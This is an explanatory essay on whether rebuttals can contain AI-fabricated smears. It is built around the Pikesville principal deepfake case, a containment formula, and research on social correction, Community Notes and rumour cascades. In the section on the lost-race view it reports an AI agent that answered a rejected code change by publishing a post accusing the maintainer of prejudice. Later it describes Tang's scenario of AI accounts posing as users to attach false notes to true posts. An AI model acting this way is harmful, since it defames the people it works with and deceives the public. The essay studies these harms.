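# Can a target's friends, colleagues and platforms contain an AI-fabricated attack on their reputation?

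## A faked recording of a school principal, and how containment can be measured

A fabricated reputational attack is false content made to damage a named person's standing, such as a cloned voice, a doctored photograph, or an invented accusation presented as a news story. Forgers made such content before computers, but AI tools have cut the price to a few dollars, so the target no longer has to be famous. Once the falsehood is circulating, people who know the target can contradict it, and the platforms that carry it can label it or remove it. How much this helps depends on who sees the contradiction, when they see it, and whether they believe it.

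A 2024 case in Maryland, which targeted a school principal, is unusually well documented because it led to a criminal prosecution and two civil lawsuits, and because reporters returned months later to ask local people what they thought. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped the police analyse the evidence, described the principal in Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024) as "just some guy trying to get through his day".

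### The first day

Pikesville is a suburb of Baltimore with large Black and Jewish populations, and its high school has around 900 pupils. On 17 January 2024 the Instagram account @murder_ink_bmore, which covers crime in Baltimore, posted an audio clip and named the school's principal, Eric Eiswert, as the speaker. The voice complained about "ungrateful Black kids", disparaged several staff members, and threatened to "join the other side" if one more Jewish resident complained. It sounded like a secret recording of a private conversation with a colleague called Kathy.

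Eiswert had said none of it. Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had made the clip with voice-cloning software, which learns a voice from a sample and reads typed text aloud in that voice. Eiswert had been looking into a payment of $1,916 from school funds to Darien's roommate, and had warned Darien that the school might not renew his contract. *Life will never be the same* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports the statement of facts that a prosecutor later read in court. Darien bought a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded audio of a private conversation the two men had in Eiswert's office in 2023. Someone then edited the result and added background noise. The script was also careful, using school jargon and staff names and including Darien himself among the people it insulted.

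On 16 January an anonymous Gmail account sent the file to three teachers, including Darien. According to Lake's CNN report *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language*, which draws on police documents, a teacher who did not get on with Eiswert then passed the file to a student she knew would spread it quickly. She also sent it to media outlets and to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The clip therefore reached the public from inside the school, which must have made it more plausible.

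The clip spread from Instagram to TikTok and X. According to Kushner's *Welcome to Fakesville* (2024), the Instagram account had 240,000 followers, and the next jump came at five in the afternoon, when DeRay Mckesson reposted the clip to some 900,000 followers on X. Mckesson, a civil rights activist whom Eiswert had once taught, called for Eiswert's immediate dismissal. Within hours, one of the most shared copies was well on its way to two million views, about sixty times the population of Pikesville, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*. Education Week (2024) counted more than 27,000 shares. Death threats followed, and by that evening police were guarding Eiswert's house.

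The denial was quick as well. When the Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, asked the principal's union for comment, its executive director, Billy Burke, said, "We believe that it is AI generated. He did not say that." *Audio Recording Allegedly Features Pikesville High Principal Making Offensive Comments* (2024), an article in the local magazine Jmore dated the same day, mentioned the union's claim. At eight that evening a detective went to Eiswert's home, and Eiswert told him the conversation had never taken place. Listeners had worked out that "Kathy" must be the vice principal, Kathy Albert. Dieterle reported for the Baltimore Fishbowl, a local news site, that Albert also told the police she had never had the conversation.

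So within a day of the post, someone who knew the target had rebutted it publicly, and the only other person supposedly in the room had rebutted it privately. Neither rebuttal helped much at the time. Kristen Griffith, the Banner's education reporter, told the BBC that when she published the union's explanation, her readers were not convinced. Many saw it as an attempt to dodge responsibility, and it added to the anger.

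Their suspicion had some basis. In the same first report, Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, pointed out that chief executives and public officials had already blamed AI for things they really had said. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, documents an example from July 2023, six months earlier. The politician Mubarak Ardol responded to an embarrassing recording by posting that opponents had generated it with AI, and investigations showed that it was genuine. A guilty principal would have made the same claim as Eiswert's union. Checking the voice didn't help much either, because a cloned voice is meant to sound like the original. Alfie Malone, a Baltimore postman and podcaster, told the BBC that he had looked up real recordings of Eiswert before he shared the clip, and they sounded the same.

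### Ninety-nine days

The school district put Eiswert on paid leave and handed the school to other administrators. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, wrote to the school community that the district could not "confirm the veracity of this recording at this time", but in the same message she called the statements in it "highly offensive" and "deeply disturbing". Atlanta Black Star's *He Did Not Say That* quotes the county executive, who called the statements "abhorrent" and expected swift action to follow the investigation. Neither official blamed Eiswert, but a parent who read either message would have learned mainly that something terrible had happened at the school.

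About a week later, The Banner sought out people who knew Eiswert. Geraldine Hastings, who had run the social studies department at his previous school, said, "That's not Eric." Kate Hamill, who had taught down the hall from him, remembered him as one of the strongest supporters of a diversity programme that other staff resisted. Former pupils were more critical. Mckesson, a former pupil, had already written that the remarks came as no surprise. Another, who knew Eiswert as an assistant principal, called him the "meanest" of the administrators and recalled that Black students got harsher punishments than white ones. A senior at Pikesville said she had had concerns about his views before the clip appeared. People who knew Eiswert disagreed about him, and those who vouched for him were mostly former colleagues from another school, some of whom had not been in daily contact with him for years.

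Those who were closer had reasons to avoid attention. Burke addressed the school board by telephone that week because, he said, he had received harassing emails and did not feel safe coming in person. Albert, who could have contradicted the clip with more authority than anyone except Eiswert, later said she had been a target too.

Two weeks after the post the inquiry was still open, and a spokesperson for the district would say only that Eiswert was "not in the building", as Price (2024) reported for the *Baltimore Sun*. Nearly two months in, The Banner published the opinion of two specialists, the director of a university media forensics laboratory and the head of a detection company, that the evidence of AI generation was overwhelming. Eiswert made his first public statement, in writing, on 26 March. The police confirmed the fake on 25 April, when they arrested Darien. The announcement,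 Baltimore County Police's *Athletic Director Charged in Pikesville High School AI Case* (2024), cited two forensic analysts and spoke of "conclusive evidence the recording was not authentic". That was 99 days after the Instagram post. (It may have been 100 days after the clip first appeared online: prosecutors later said that it was on social media about half an hour after the email of 16 January.)

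Part of the delay came from the police trying to prove that the recording was not genuine, that AI had produced it and that Darien was behind it, which needed different kinds of evidence. *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio*, a review of the litigation by the Maryland lawyer Berman, describes the testimony of the main expert, Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver. Prosecutors cited Grigoras as having found traces of AI-generated content, but at the hearing he could not say that AI had made the clip, because someone had edited it and added noise. He was firm that it was not an original recording, since the voice ran for 44 seconds without a breath and the signal had six major breaks. The strongest proof of AI came from Darien's phone, where detectives found searches for voice cloning and the trail to the website, but it took them nine months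 to get into the phone.

Clearing Eiswert required only a finding that the recording was not genuine, and his January 2025 lawsuit centered on that point. According to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*, his union said it gave the district a forensic expert's analysis within 48 hours of the post. The complaint, quoted by K-12 Dive, said the analysis found the audio was "compiled in a fraudulent and deceptive manner" and possibly fabricated outright with AI. Administrators nevertheless "refused to correct the record", a phrase Law&Crime used in its headline. The complaint also alleged that the district locked Eiswert out of his email and cut him off from colleagues. If so, the district took away his easiest way to ask them to speak up.

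These are allegations, and no court ruled on them. The Banner reported that the district settled in the autumn of 2025 on terms that neither side disclosed. At the press conference in April 2024, a reporter asked why the district had waited three months. Rogers said it had made clear that it could not vouch for the recording and had asked everyone not to rush to judgement. The district had reason to be cautious, because wrongly declaring a recording fake does serious harm to the pupils insulted in it. But according to the union, the district had expert evidence from the first week and told parents only that it could not be sure.

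### Afterwards

The BBC's reporter visited Pikesville in August 2024, four months after the police announcement. A woman named Sharon, who lived opposite the school, talked for several minutes as though the clip were real, until her husband reminded her from the car that it was a fake. She agreed that she had found that out later, and said that she was still angry. Malone had spoken that same day to a friend who had no idea that the clip was AI-generated. He thought many people in the city did not know. These are a few conversations and not a survey, and they cannot tell us what proportion of listeners still believed the clip. They do separate two problems. Malone's friend had never come across the rebuttal. Sharon had, and had accepted it, and it had not undone the effect. (The question of why corrected beliefs linger belongs to the psychology of correction, which a later section takes up.)

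Kushner found in August 2024 that many of the original posts calling for Eiswert's dismissal were also still online, including Mckesson's.

Eiswert never went back to Pikesville High. On the day of the arrest, the superintendent told staff and families that other administrators would run the school until the summer (Rogers, 2024, *April 24, 2024 Staff and Community Update*, dated the previous day). Eiswert became principal of Sparrows Point Middle School, in the same district, on 1 July 2024, according to KTVZ's *Former Pikesville High School Principal framed in racist AI recording*. His lawyers described the move as a further breach of his contract. In court in April 2025, he said he was slowly rebuilding his career. The judge thought a "good section of the community" would always see him differently, "whether it's deserved or not".

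Albert, whose only alleged part in the recording was as a listener, moved to another school in June 2024 and filed her own lawsuit against Darien and the district on 1 June 2026. According to The Banner, she alleges that parents and students called her a racist, that strangers threatened her online, and that the top search results for her name still refer to the clip. Berman's review lists the case as pending.

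Darien entered an Alford plea in April 2025 to one count of disturbing school operations, meaning he did not admit guilt but accepted that prosecutors had the evidence to convict him. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail, out of a maximum of six. Separately, on 10 November 2026 (Segelbaum, 2026, *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*), a federal judge sentenced him to 20 years for sexually exploiting boys aged 14 to 17. There were eight victims, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026). Investigators discovered those crimes after his arrest over the recording, but the 20-year sentence does not show how the law punishes someone for faking a voice.

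### Terms for measuring what a rebuttal does

Calling the Pikesville rebuttal a failure, or a success because the truth came out and the culprit went to jail, combines things that can be measured separately.

The **exposed audience** is everyone who saw or heard the falsehood. Nobody knows its size for the Pikesville clip. The figure of two million views is the number of plays of one copy on one platform, not the number of people who heard it. Some people heard the audio without seeing a public post. One resident told The Banner that the teacher of a current events course at his synagogue had sent it to the class.

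The **deciding audience** is the part of the exposed audience whose opinion affects the target's job, safety or relationships. For Eiswert's job, this meant the superintendent and the school board, along with the parents, pupils and staff whose confidence a principal needs. With a school of around 900 pupils, that is a few thousand people at most, a tiny fraction of those who heard the clip. For his safety, the deciding audience also includes distant strangers who have no say over his job but send death threats or might act on them, and nobody can pick these people out of two million views in advance. A correction that reaches every parent would protect his job but leave the danger from these strangers largely unchanged.

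**Social correction** is a rebuttal by ordinary people, such as friends, colleagues or strangers, rather than by a professional fact-checker. Hastings and Hamill offered one when they spoke to The Banner, and Sharon's husband did so from the car. Burke is a borderline case because he knew Eiswert but was also speaking for a union whose job is to defend its members, so readers could discount what he said. The term does not cover the detection specialists or the police analysts.

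**Coverage** is the share of the exposed audience that also sees the rebuttal. Malone's friend, who heard the clip but never heard that it was fake, counts as exposed but not covered. A true and prompt rebuttal can still have almost no coverage. Albert's denial was probably the most informative statement anyone made on 17 January, but she made it to a detective, and The Banner's early reports quoted Burke and not her.

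**Lag** is the time between the first appearance of the falsehood and that of the rebuttal, so it depends on which rebuttal is counted. In this case, the lag was a matter of hours for the union's denial, about eight weeks for the detection specialists' opinion, and 99 days for the police confirmation.

**Containment**, finally, is the reduction in the number of people left believing the falsehood, compared with what would have happened with no rebuttal. It is the measure that matters to the target, and the hardest to observe, because no one can see what would have happened without the rebuttal. The police announcement may have persuaded most of Pikesville that the recording was fake, or people may have been coming to doubt it anyway. Howard Libit, the director of the Baltimore Jewish Council, said after the arrest that the recording had seemed "odd and suspicious" from the beginning, according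 to Lapin, in *Former employee used AI to frame Baltimore school principal*. People who never believed the clip do not count towards containment, because the rebuttal did not change their minds.

### A simple model

The terms fit together in a short formula:

**remaining believers = N · b · [ f(1 − r·p) + (1 − f)(1 − c)(1 − p) ]**

The symbols mean the following.

- *N* is the number of people who would see the falsehood if nobody intervened.
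- *b* is the share of viewers who believe it.
- *f* is the share of *N* who see it before the rebuttal appears.
- *r* is the share of those early viewers who later see the rebuttal.
- *p* is the share of believers whom the rebuttal persuades, once they have seen it.
- *c* is the share of later views that the rebuttal prevents, for instance because a platform removes the post or because people stop resharing it.

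The bracket treats early and late viewers separately. Early viewers have already heard the falsehood, so the rebuttal has to reach them (*r*) and then convince them (*p*). A fraction *r·p* of the early believers change their minds, leaving 1 − *r·p* who still believe it. Late viewers arrive after the rebuttal exists. Because of the rebuttal, a share *c* of them never see the falsehood. The rest see both together, and a share 1 − *p* of those who would have believed the falsehood still do. Multiplying by *N·b* converts the shares into numbers of people. With no rebuttal, *r*, *p* and *c* are all zero, the bracket equals one, and *N·b* believers remain. Containment is that number minus the formula's result.

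Suppose that *N* = 10,000, *b* = 0.5, *f* = 0.8, *r* = 0.1, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for Pikesville or anywhere else. With no rebuttal, 5,000 people would believe the falsehood. With a rebuttal, 8,000 people still see the falsehood first, and 4,000 of them believe it. The rebuttal later reaches a tenth of those believers, 400 people, and persuades half, so 3,800 still believe. Of the other 2,000 people, the rebuttal keeps 1,000 from seeing the falsehood. The remaining 1,000 see both. Of these, 500 would have believed the falsehood, and the rebuttal persuades half, which leaves 250. That makes 4,050 believers in total, so containment is 950 people, or 19 per cent of the 5,000 who would have believed without a rebuttal.

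In the same figures, 1,800 of the 9,000 people who saw the falsehood also saw the rebuttal (800 early viewers and 1,000 late ones), so coverage is 20 per cent.

The table gives the result of changing the inputs, with everything else as in the starting case.

| Change | Remaining believers | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| No rebuttal | 5,000 | 0 |
| Starting case | 4,050 | 950 |
| The rebuttal prevents every later view (*c* = 1) | 3,800 | 1,200 |
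| The rebuttal persuades everyone who sees it (*p* = 1) | 3,600 | 1,400 |
| The rebuttal reaches 60% of early viewers (*r* = 0.6) | 3,050 | 1,950 |
| Only 40% see the falsehood first (*f* = 0.4) | 2,650 | 2,350 |
| *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4 together | 2,150 | 2,850 |

In this example, even a perfectly convincing rebuttal leaves 3,600 believers, because nine in ten of the people who needed it never see it. Getting the rebuttal to more people helps more than making it more convincing, and releasing it earlier helps most. Someone who believes the fake before the rebuttal comes out has a 95 per cent chance of continuing to believe it, while someone who would have believed it but first encounters it after the rebuttal has a 25 per cent chance of believing it. Each person whom a faster rebuttal moves from the first group to the second is therefore 70 percentage points less likely to end up believing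 the fake.

Lag has no separate symbol because it acts through *f*, together with the speed at which the falsehood reaches its audience. A one-day lag matters little for a rumour that spreads through an office over a month, but it makes a correction almost useless against a clip that gets most of its views by the first evening. The later discussion of Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections, includes measured lags and coverage.

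The ranking in the table depends on a starting case in which the rebuttal is fairly persuasive, and the Pikesville denial was not. The following invented example keeps *N* and *b* as they were, sets *r* at 0.3, and sets *c* at zero because so many of the posts stayed up. A same-day denial that comes before 60 per cent of the views but persuades only one believer in ten leaves 4,640 believers out of 5,000. A police confirmation that comes after 99 per cent of the views but persuades eight in ten of those it reaches leaves about 3,770, so the slower rebuttal does better. A same-day rebuttal as convincing as the police announcement would leave 2,120. If the union's account of its forensic analysis is right, the district could have come closer to that result in January.

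The formula can overstate how well rebuttals work in three ways. It assumes that every late viewer who sees the falsehood also sees the rebuttal, which is roughly true of a label attached to a post but not of a copy that somebody has downloaded and sent to a class. Because *p* cannot fall below zero, the formula cannot represent a denial that makes people angrier, as the union's did with some of The Banner's readers. It also treats a person as either believing the falsehood or not, so Sharon, who knew that the clip was fake and was still angry, would count as a success.

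It also gives everybody the same weight, which is wrong from the target's point of view. Running it twice fixes this, once for the whole exposed audience and once for the deciding audience with its own values. The two results can differ a great deal. Few of the strangers who played the clip on X were likely to hear from Baltimore County again, so *r* was small for them whatever anyone did. The parents at Pikesville High were on the district's mailing list. The district wrote to them on the day the clip came out and could have written again on any later day.

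## Three answers to the question

People who have studied or lived through online falsehoods disagree about what a rebuttal can do. Some hold the network view, that the target's own circle can be relied on to contain an attack. Others hold the lost-race view, that the falsehood does its damage before anyone can answer it. Still others hold the delivery view, that a rebuttal works only when whoever controls the channel shows it to the people who saw the falsehood.

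Few people hold any of the three answers in pure form. Most of the research behind them concerns false claims about health or politics, where the truth is usually on record. But there is no record of what a school principal said in his office, and this weakens some of the arguments more than others.

### The network can contain the attack

The case for relying on friends and colleagues has four premises:

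1. People accept a correction more readily from someone they know than from a stranger.
2. A public correction also persuades bystanders, so one person who speaks up can reach many.
3. Ordinary users can answer falsehoods that professional fact-checkers will never get to.
4. The target needs to convince only the deciding audience, and most of those people know the target or know somebody who does.

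If all four hold, friends and colleagues can prevent most of the harm even when the wider exposed audience never hears from them.

The claim about bystanders comes from Leticia Bode of Georgetown University and Emily Vraga of the University of Minnesota, who call the process "observed correction". In *Observed Correction* (2025), they argue that people who see one user publicly correct another end up with a more accurate understanding of the topic. Vraga describes public correction as a "flexible, scalable, and immediate response". In *Do the right thing* (2020), Bode, Vraga and Tully showed 610 people a mock Twitter feed containing a false claim about raw milk, and replies that called the poster an idiot reduced belief in the claim as much as courteous ones did. This suggests that a target's friends can help even if their replies are angry.

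Researchers of messaging apps add that friends may be the only people able to correct a rumour on WhatsApp, because its chats are encrypted and outside fact-checkers can't see a family group or reply in it. Badrinathan and Chauchard (2024), in *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"*, tested corrections by fellow users in an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India. Participants saw an invented group chat in which one member posted a rumour and another disputed it, as the researchers describe in *Fake news is here to stay. But it can be countered easily* (ThePrint). A bare expression of doubt, like the one in the paper's title, worked about as well as a reply that cited a credible source. This matters for a fabricated recording because friends rarely have forensic evidence. A former colleague of the Pikesville principal made this kind of simple correction by telling The Banner, "That's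 not Eric".

A rebuttal may also spread further through close relationships. Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2022), in *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp*, found that people passed on debunking messages more often when the sender was close to them or a political ally. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) cites a study of COVID-19 falsehoods on Twitter in which ordinary citizens wrote 96 per cent of the refuting posts, and *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) suggests that users may avoid the capacity limits that professional fact-checkers face.

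None of these researchers argues that only the deciding audience matters. That premise turns their findings into a defence for an individual by reducing the number of listeners to reach from millions to a few hundred or a few thousand. It has less research behind it than the other premises, and it suits an office dispute better than an attack that brings death threats from strangers.

The researchers themselves point out some difficulties. Bode and Vraga (2021) write in *Value for Correction* that observed correction "needs to scale", meaning many users must regularly correct one another, and they report in a later book that people are often reluctant to do so. Chadwick, in *Misinformation Rules!?*, finds that close personal bonds in small messaging groups create trust but also make a falsehood emotionally harder to challenge. Closeness can therefore make a friend more credible but less willing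 to speak. A single target needs particular people to speak rather than a mass movement of correctors. In Pikesville, the best placed of them, Kathy Albert, spoke to a detective.

In a mock feed or chat, the correction sits directly under the falsehood, so everyone assigned to see the correction sees both at once. The experiments therefore estimate only persuasion, *p* in the formula, and cannot measure lag or how many people a friend's reply would have reached. Vraga treats public correction as only one part of a "Swiss-cheese approach", in which several imperfect defences cover each other's holes.

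### The rebuttal loses the race

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, after he rejected code submitted by an AI agent, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* includes his conclusion: "Smear campaigns work. Living a life above reproach will not defend you." The second sentence contradicts the network view that a good name among those who know you is the defence.

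The pessimistic case needs only three premises:

1. A falsehood reaches most of its audience before anyone can answer it.
2. The answer mostly reaches other people.
3. Some of those who hear the answer, and accept it, still think worse of the target.

It follows that even an excellent rebuttal leaves most of the damage in place.

The head start comes from what Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, calls the "bullshit asymmetry principle", the idea that refuting nonsense takes far more work than producing it. He does not think the people who believed the agent were foolish, because checking every claim one reads is "an impossibly large amount of work". Alani and Burel (2025), in *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation*, write that despite extensive research their field is "largely on the losing side of the battle". They had tracked COVID-19 falsehoods on Twitter and found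 three times as many posts spreading them as posts sharing the matching fact-checks. The last premise rests on what psychologists call the continued influence effect, in which a falsehood keeps shaping a person's judgement after they have accepted its correction. Sharon in Pikesville, who knew the clip was fake and was still angry, may be an example.

Shambaugh's evidence supports part of this argument better than the rest. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's post, and less often where people had read his account or the full discussion of the code. If so, his rebuttal worked fairly well on people who read it, and the main problem was that it didn't reach the others. The estimate is informal, though, and people who chose to share his version may have favoured him already. It also covers strangers,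 few of whom have any say over his work.

He answers that last point in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, where he wonders whether the HR department at his next job will ask ChatGPT to review his application, and whether the chatbot will find the agent's post and call him "a prejudiced hypocrite". A target's friends can speak to the people who decide today, but not to an employer who will search for the target's name in five years. In her lawsuit, Albert makes a similar complaint about the results that come up under her name.

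The lost-race view still has a measurement problem. Even severe visible damage after a rebuttal does not show that the rebuttal achieved little, since the damage might have been worse without it.

### A platform or institution has to deliver the rebuttal

Those who hold the delivery view accept much of this diagnosis but think the cause can be fixed. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Most rebuttals fail because the people who saw the falsehood never see them.
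2. Only whoever controls the channel can reliably find those people again. A platform can record which accounts opened a post, and a school has its parents' addresses.
3. Most people who see a specific correction, from a source they consider fair, will take it into account.

A rebuttal contains the damage when a platform or institution attaches it to the falsehood or sends it to the people who saw the falsehood, but otherwise does little.

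The designers of Community Notes chose attachment. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, and the engineer Jay Baxter explain their choices in an interview with two colleagues (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*). Coleman says that earlier fact-checking was too slow and too small in scale, and that many people did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. X therefore shows a note to everyone only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. In a conversation that TED (2026) published, Coleman says that X's staff have "no override button". Baxter showed a graph of one post whose views stopped climbing almost as soon as a note appeared on it. He called the post typical, but he chose it himself, and views of any post slow as it ages.

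Since before the coronavirus pandemic, Avaaz, an international activist network, has campaigned for "Correct the Record", a proposal to require platforms to send corrections to everyone who saw a falsehood. In its evidence to the House of Lords, Avaaz proposed that independent fact-checkers decide what counts as disinformation. In another document, it asks that the correction be at least as prominent as the falsehood and be endorsed by media that the user trusts. Damian Collins, then chair of the British parliamentary committee on digital matters, backed the idea and said of the platforms, "We know they have the technical capability to do this", according to Nieman Lab. Facebook went part of the way in 2020 with a plan to alert users who had come across coronavirus misinformation (VentureBeat, *Facebook to alert users exposed to coronavirus misinformation*).

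X also sends notifications, but Baxter says they go to users who engaged with a post before its note appeared. Avaaz also wants to notify people who saw the post without liking it, replying to it or sharing it, and most viewers are in that group.

In the starting case of the earlier model, a label that no early viewer sees can prevent at most 1,000 of the 5,000 false beliefs, even if it works perfectly on everyone who comes later. If a notice instead reached every early viewer but persuaded only half of the believers, 2,250 people would still believe the falsehood, compared with 4,050 in the starting case.

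Supporters of delivery disagree about who should write the correction. Avaaz relies on professional fact-checkers, whom Coleman's team considers too slow and too widely distrusted. The team first published notes under contributors' names, then made them anonymous, partly because contributors did not want their names on notes about a president's post. Coleman came to think that notes "shouldn't really stand on the author's reputation". The network view is nearly the opposite, because it treats the speaker's identity as the evidence. A colleague can write in a note that they have known the target for ten years, but the raters cannot check it.

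Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, reach a similar position from research on ordinary users. They found that short replies had small and often statistically insignificant effects in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, and concluded that platform and institutional measures were "likely to be much more impactful". The experiment did not test a platform measure, so their preference for platforms is an expectation. Badrinathan also worked on the more encouraging Indian experiment, so the differing results don't reflect a dispute between opposing groups of researchers.

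Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, raised the most important objection for individuals while interviewing Coleman and Baxter for TED. Tang said that when a niche topic develops fast, too few people pay attention to produce the agreement a note requires, and five or ten hours can pass without one. Baxter replied that notes can appear within about 20 minutes of a new post, or instantly when an existing note matches the same image or video, and that AI programs now draft notes as well. Those measures make it faster to write and copy notes, but they do not supply human raters for a story that hardly anyone outside one school understands.

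Institutions can reach the audience but may not have decided whether the attack is fabricated, as with the Pikesville district's message to parents. The delivery view therefore depends on someone with authority being willing to decide quickly what is true.

### A private person and a public figure

If the network view is right, a private person should fare better against a fabricated attack than a public figure. Few people decide a teacher's future, and many of them have met the teacher. Voters decide a senator's future, but they know the senator only through the media and will discount praise from the senator's friends as loyalty.

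The delivery view implies the opposite, at least for platforms. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that Community Notes contributors favour posts from influential accounts. The poster's fame matters here, so a falsehood about a private person can attract attention when somebody prominent spreads it, as DeRay Mckesson did with the Pikesville clip. Even then, raters need something to check. Baxter's example of a note that political opponents can agree on points out that a video shows a bombing from two years earlier. Raters can check a president's faked speech against its supposed date and place and the accounts of reporters. They have none of these for a faked office conversation, so a private person would have to rely on an employer or school to investigate and then tell everyone concerned.

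On the lost-race view, public figures and private people both lose, but probably not equally. A public figure can respond on the evening news, and voters can weigh the falsehood against the good deal they already know about the person. For a private person, the falsehood may be the first and only thing most people hear. Shambaugh writes that this kind of targeted defamation used to be reserved for public figures and that "us common people" now face it too.

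The two targets rank in opposite orders under the network and delivery views, which makes the views easier to test against each other. Pikesville does not show which view is right, because neither defence was properly tested there.

### Where the three views part

Five questions of fact separate them.

1. **Do rebuttals arrive in time?** A slow reply does less harm to the network view if the deciding audience hears the story later than the public does, or waits for an investigation before acting. It does less harm to the delivery view if platforms really can go back to the early viewers.

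2. **Who hears them?** A colleague's defence may circulate mainly among people who never doubted the target. Counting replies will not settle this. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* cites a study in which Twitter users ignored 73 per cent of social corrections, but silence from the person corrected does not show how many bystanders read the exchange. Alani and Burel would count a correction as a success if it failed with the original poster and stopped bystanders from sharing the claim.

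3. **Do platforms close the gap?** This depends on the share of false posts that ever get a note, on how long the note takes, and on whether people who scrolled past the post hear about it. A system that works well for war footage could still do almost nothing for a teacher.

4. **Are rebuttals believed?** Friends may be more persuasive than strangers on health rumours and less so on an accusation, because the friends of a guilty person would also deny it. Doubt can be effective without being accurate, too. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, an experiment with 6,621 people in the United Kingdom, Germany and Italy, found that corrections by other users lowered belief in true news as well as false. A target's friends could benefit from that, and so could an attacker who disputes their defence.

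5. **Does AI shift the balance?** Shambaugh argues that one person with a hundred agents can now attack thousands of people, and the number of friends each of those people has stays the same. Someone who can clone a principal's voice can clone a colleague's as well, and produce a false confirmation. On the other side, Coleman said in April 2026 that the number of notes showing on X had doubled in four months, with AI drafting some of them. He also said that he could not guarantee the problem would be solved. Tang described how the same tools might turn the system against a target: thousands of AI accounts pose as users of opposing politics, wait until the moment matters, and then agree to put a corrective note on a post that is true.

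## How fast and how far falsehoods and rebuttals travel

Data on how rumours spread can partly show whether rebuttals arrive in time and who hears them. Researchers have collected such data on Facebook, Twitter (now X) and WhatsApp. The two best-known studies, from 2014 and 2018, used the companies' own records, but the platforms have changed a great deal since then.

### What a cascade records

A cascade is the tree of reshares that grows from one original post. Suppose Ann posts a clip, Ben and Carla reshare it from her, and Dev reshares it from Ben. The cascade's size, the number of people who posted or reshared, is four. Its depth, the number of steps from Ann to the most distant resharer, is two. Its maximum breadth, the largest number of people at any one step, is also two (Ben and Carla). Speed is the time the cascade takes to reach a given size or depth. Structural virality is low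 when most people reshare directly from one popular account and high when the clip passes from person to person in long chains.

A rumour can have many cascades, because anyone who downloads a clip and uploads it again starts a new one. The copies of the Pikesville recording on Instagram, TikTok and X were therefore one rumour with at least three cascades.

A cascade's size is the number of people who shared something, and the audience is usually far larger. The Pikesville clip had far more plays than shares. The shape of the tree is harder to recover than its size. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains that X, Bluesky, Threads and Mastodon credit every reshare to the original poster. In the example above, the public record would show Dev resharing directly from Ann. Researchers outside the companies have to guess the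 missing links, and they have more room for error in larger cascades.

### Snopes links under Facebook rumours

*Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) could rebuild the trees of shares from clicks and views because most of the team worked at Facebook. To find rumours among the site's photos, the team looked for comments that linked to Snopes, a website that investigates urban legends and viral claims. If nearly all the Snopes links under a photo pointed to the same article, they assumed the photo carried that rumour and used Snopes's verdict on it. From July and August 2013 they collected 249,035 such comments on 16,672 cascades, which together contained 62 million shares.

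People posted these comments to warn a friend that a story was false, or sometimes to confirm that an unlikely one was true. The study is therefore an early large-scale look at social correction, though in this case the commenters could point to a professional's article.

Someone who had reshared a false rumour was 4.4 times as likely to delete it if a Snopes link appeared in the comments. The comparison allows for differences between rumours, but it is not an experiment, and people whose friends check facts may be readier to delete things anyway. One of the largest effects was for posts in the summer of 2013 that made false claims about photographs of Trayvon Martin, the teenager whose killing was then the subject of a criminal trial. Some versions showed a rapper instead of Martin. Friggeri and colleagues suggest that people may have been embarrassed by the mistake, but also that a Snopes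 link may simply have been a sign that a resharer's friends disagreed with them about the trial.

The cascades still kept growing. Only about one in 290 reshares of a false rumour received a Snopes link, so even a large effect on those reshares left nearly all the copies in place. A false tip about how to recognise a two-way mirror drew 1,346 comments with Snopes links and 140,331 shares. A chain message known as "money bags" drew 908 such comments and more than 1.2 million shares. *The strange truth about fiction* (Adamic, Friggeri and colleagues, 2014), the team's summary for general readers, describes the spread of rumours as "largely unaffected".

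Slow correction was not the main reason false rumours kept spreading. Among reshares that received a Snopes link within a day, the first link came after a median of 1.3 hours, while the median gap between a reshare and the further reshares it prompted was 1.9 hours. Resharing of false rumours dropped just after the link appeared, but some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, since a correction is most likely to arrive while a post is getting the most attention. Still, 52 per cent of the further resharing of false rumours happened after the link appeared. People may have ignored it, or newer comments may have pushed it out of sight.

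### Rumours that change and come back

The same paper also covers older rumours, which people spread between 2009 and 2011 by copying a text and pasting it as their own status. Anyone could edit the text, so the rumours changed. The money-bags message promised money to those who passed it on, and claimed that a month with five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays comes once every 823 years. Such a month actually comes about once a year. One version named October, which was right in 2010, and another named July, which was right in 2011, but every version kept the 823-year claim.

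The message came in bursts separated by weeks or months when hardly anyone posted it, and different versions dominated different bursts. A revival of the October version in January 2011, when it was already out of date, seems to have set off the July one. Hundreds of people posted corrections during these months, but few others copied them, and Friggeri and colleagues note that the corrections did not promise anybody money.

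A target therefore has to expect the accusation to return in a different form, possibly after everyone who could rebut it has stopped paying attention. A correction that depends on the exact wording or image of the first version may not apply to the next. People made these variants by hand, and AI tools make them much easier to produce, as a later section discusses.

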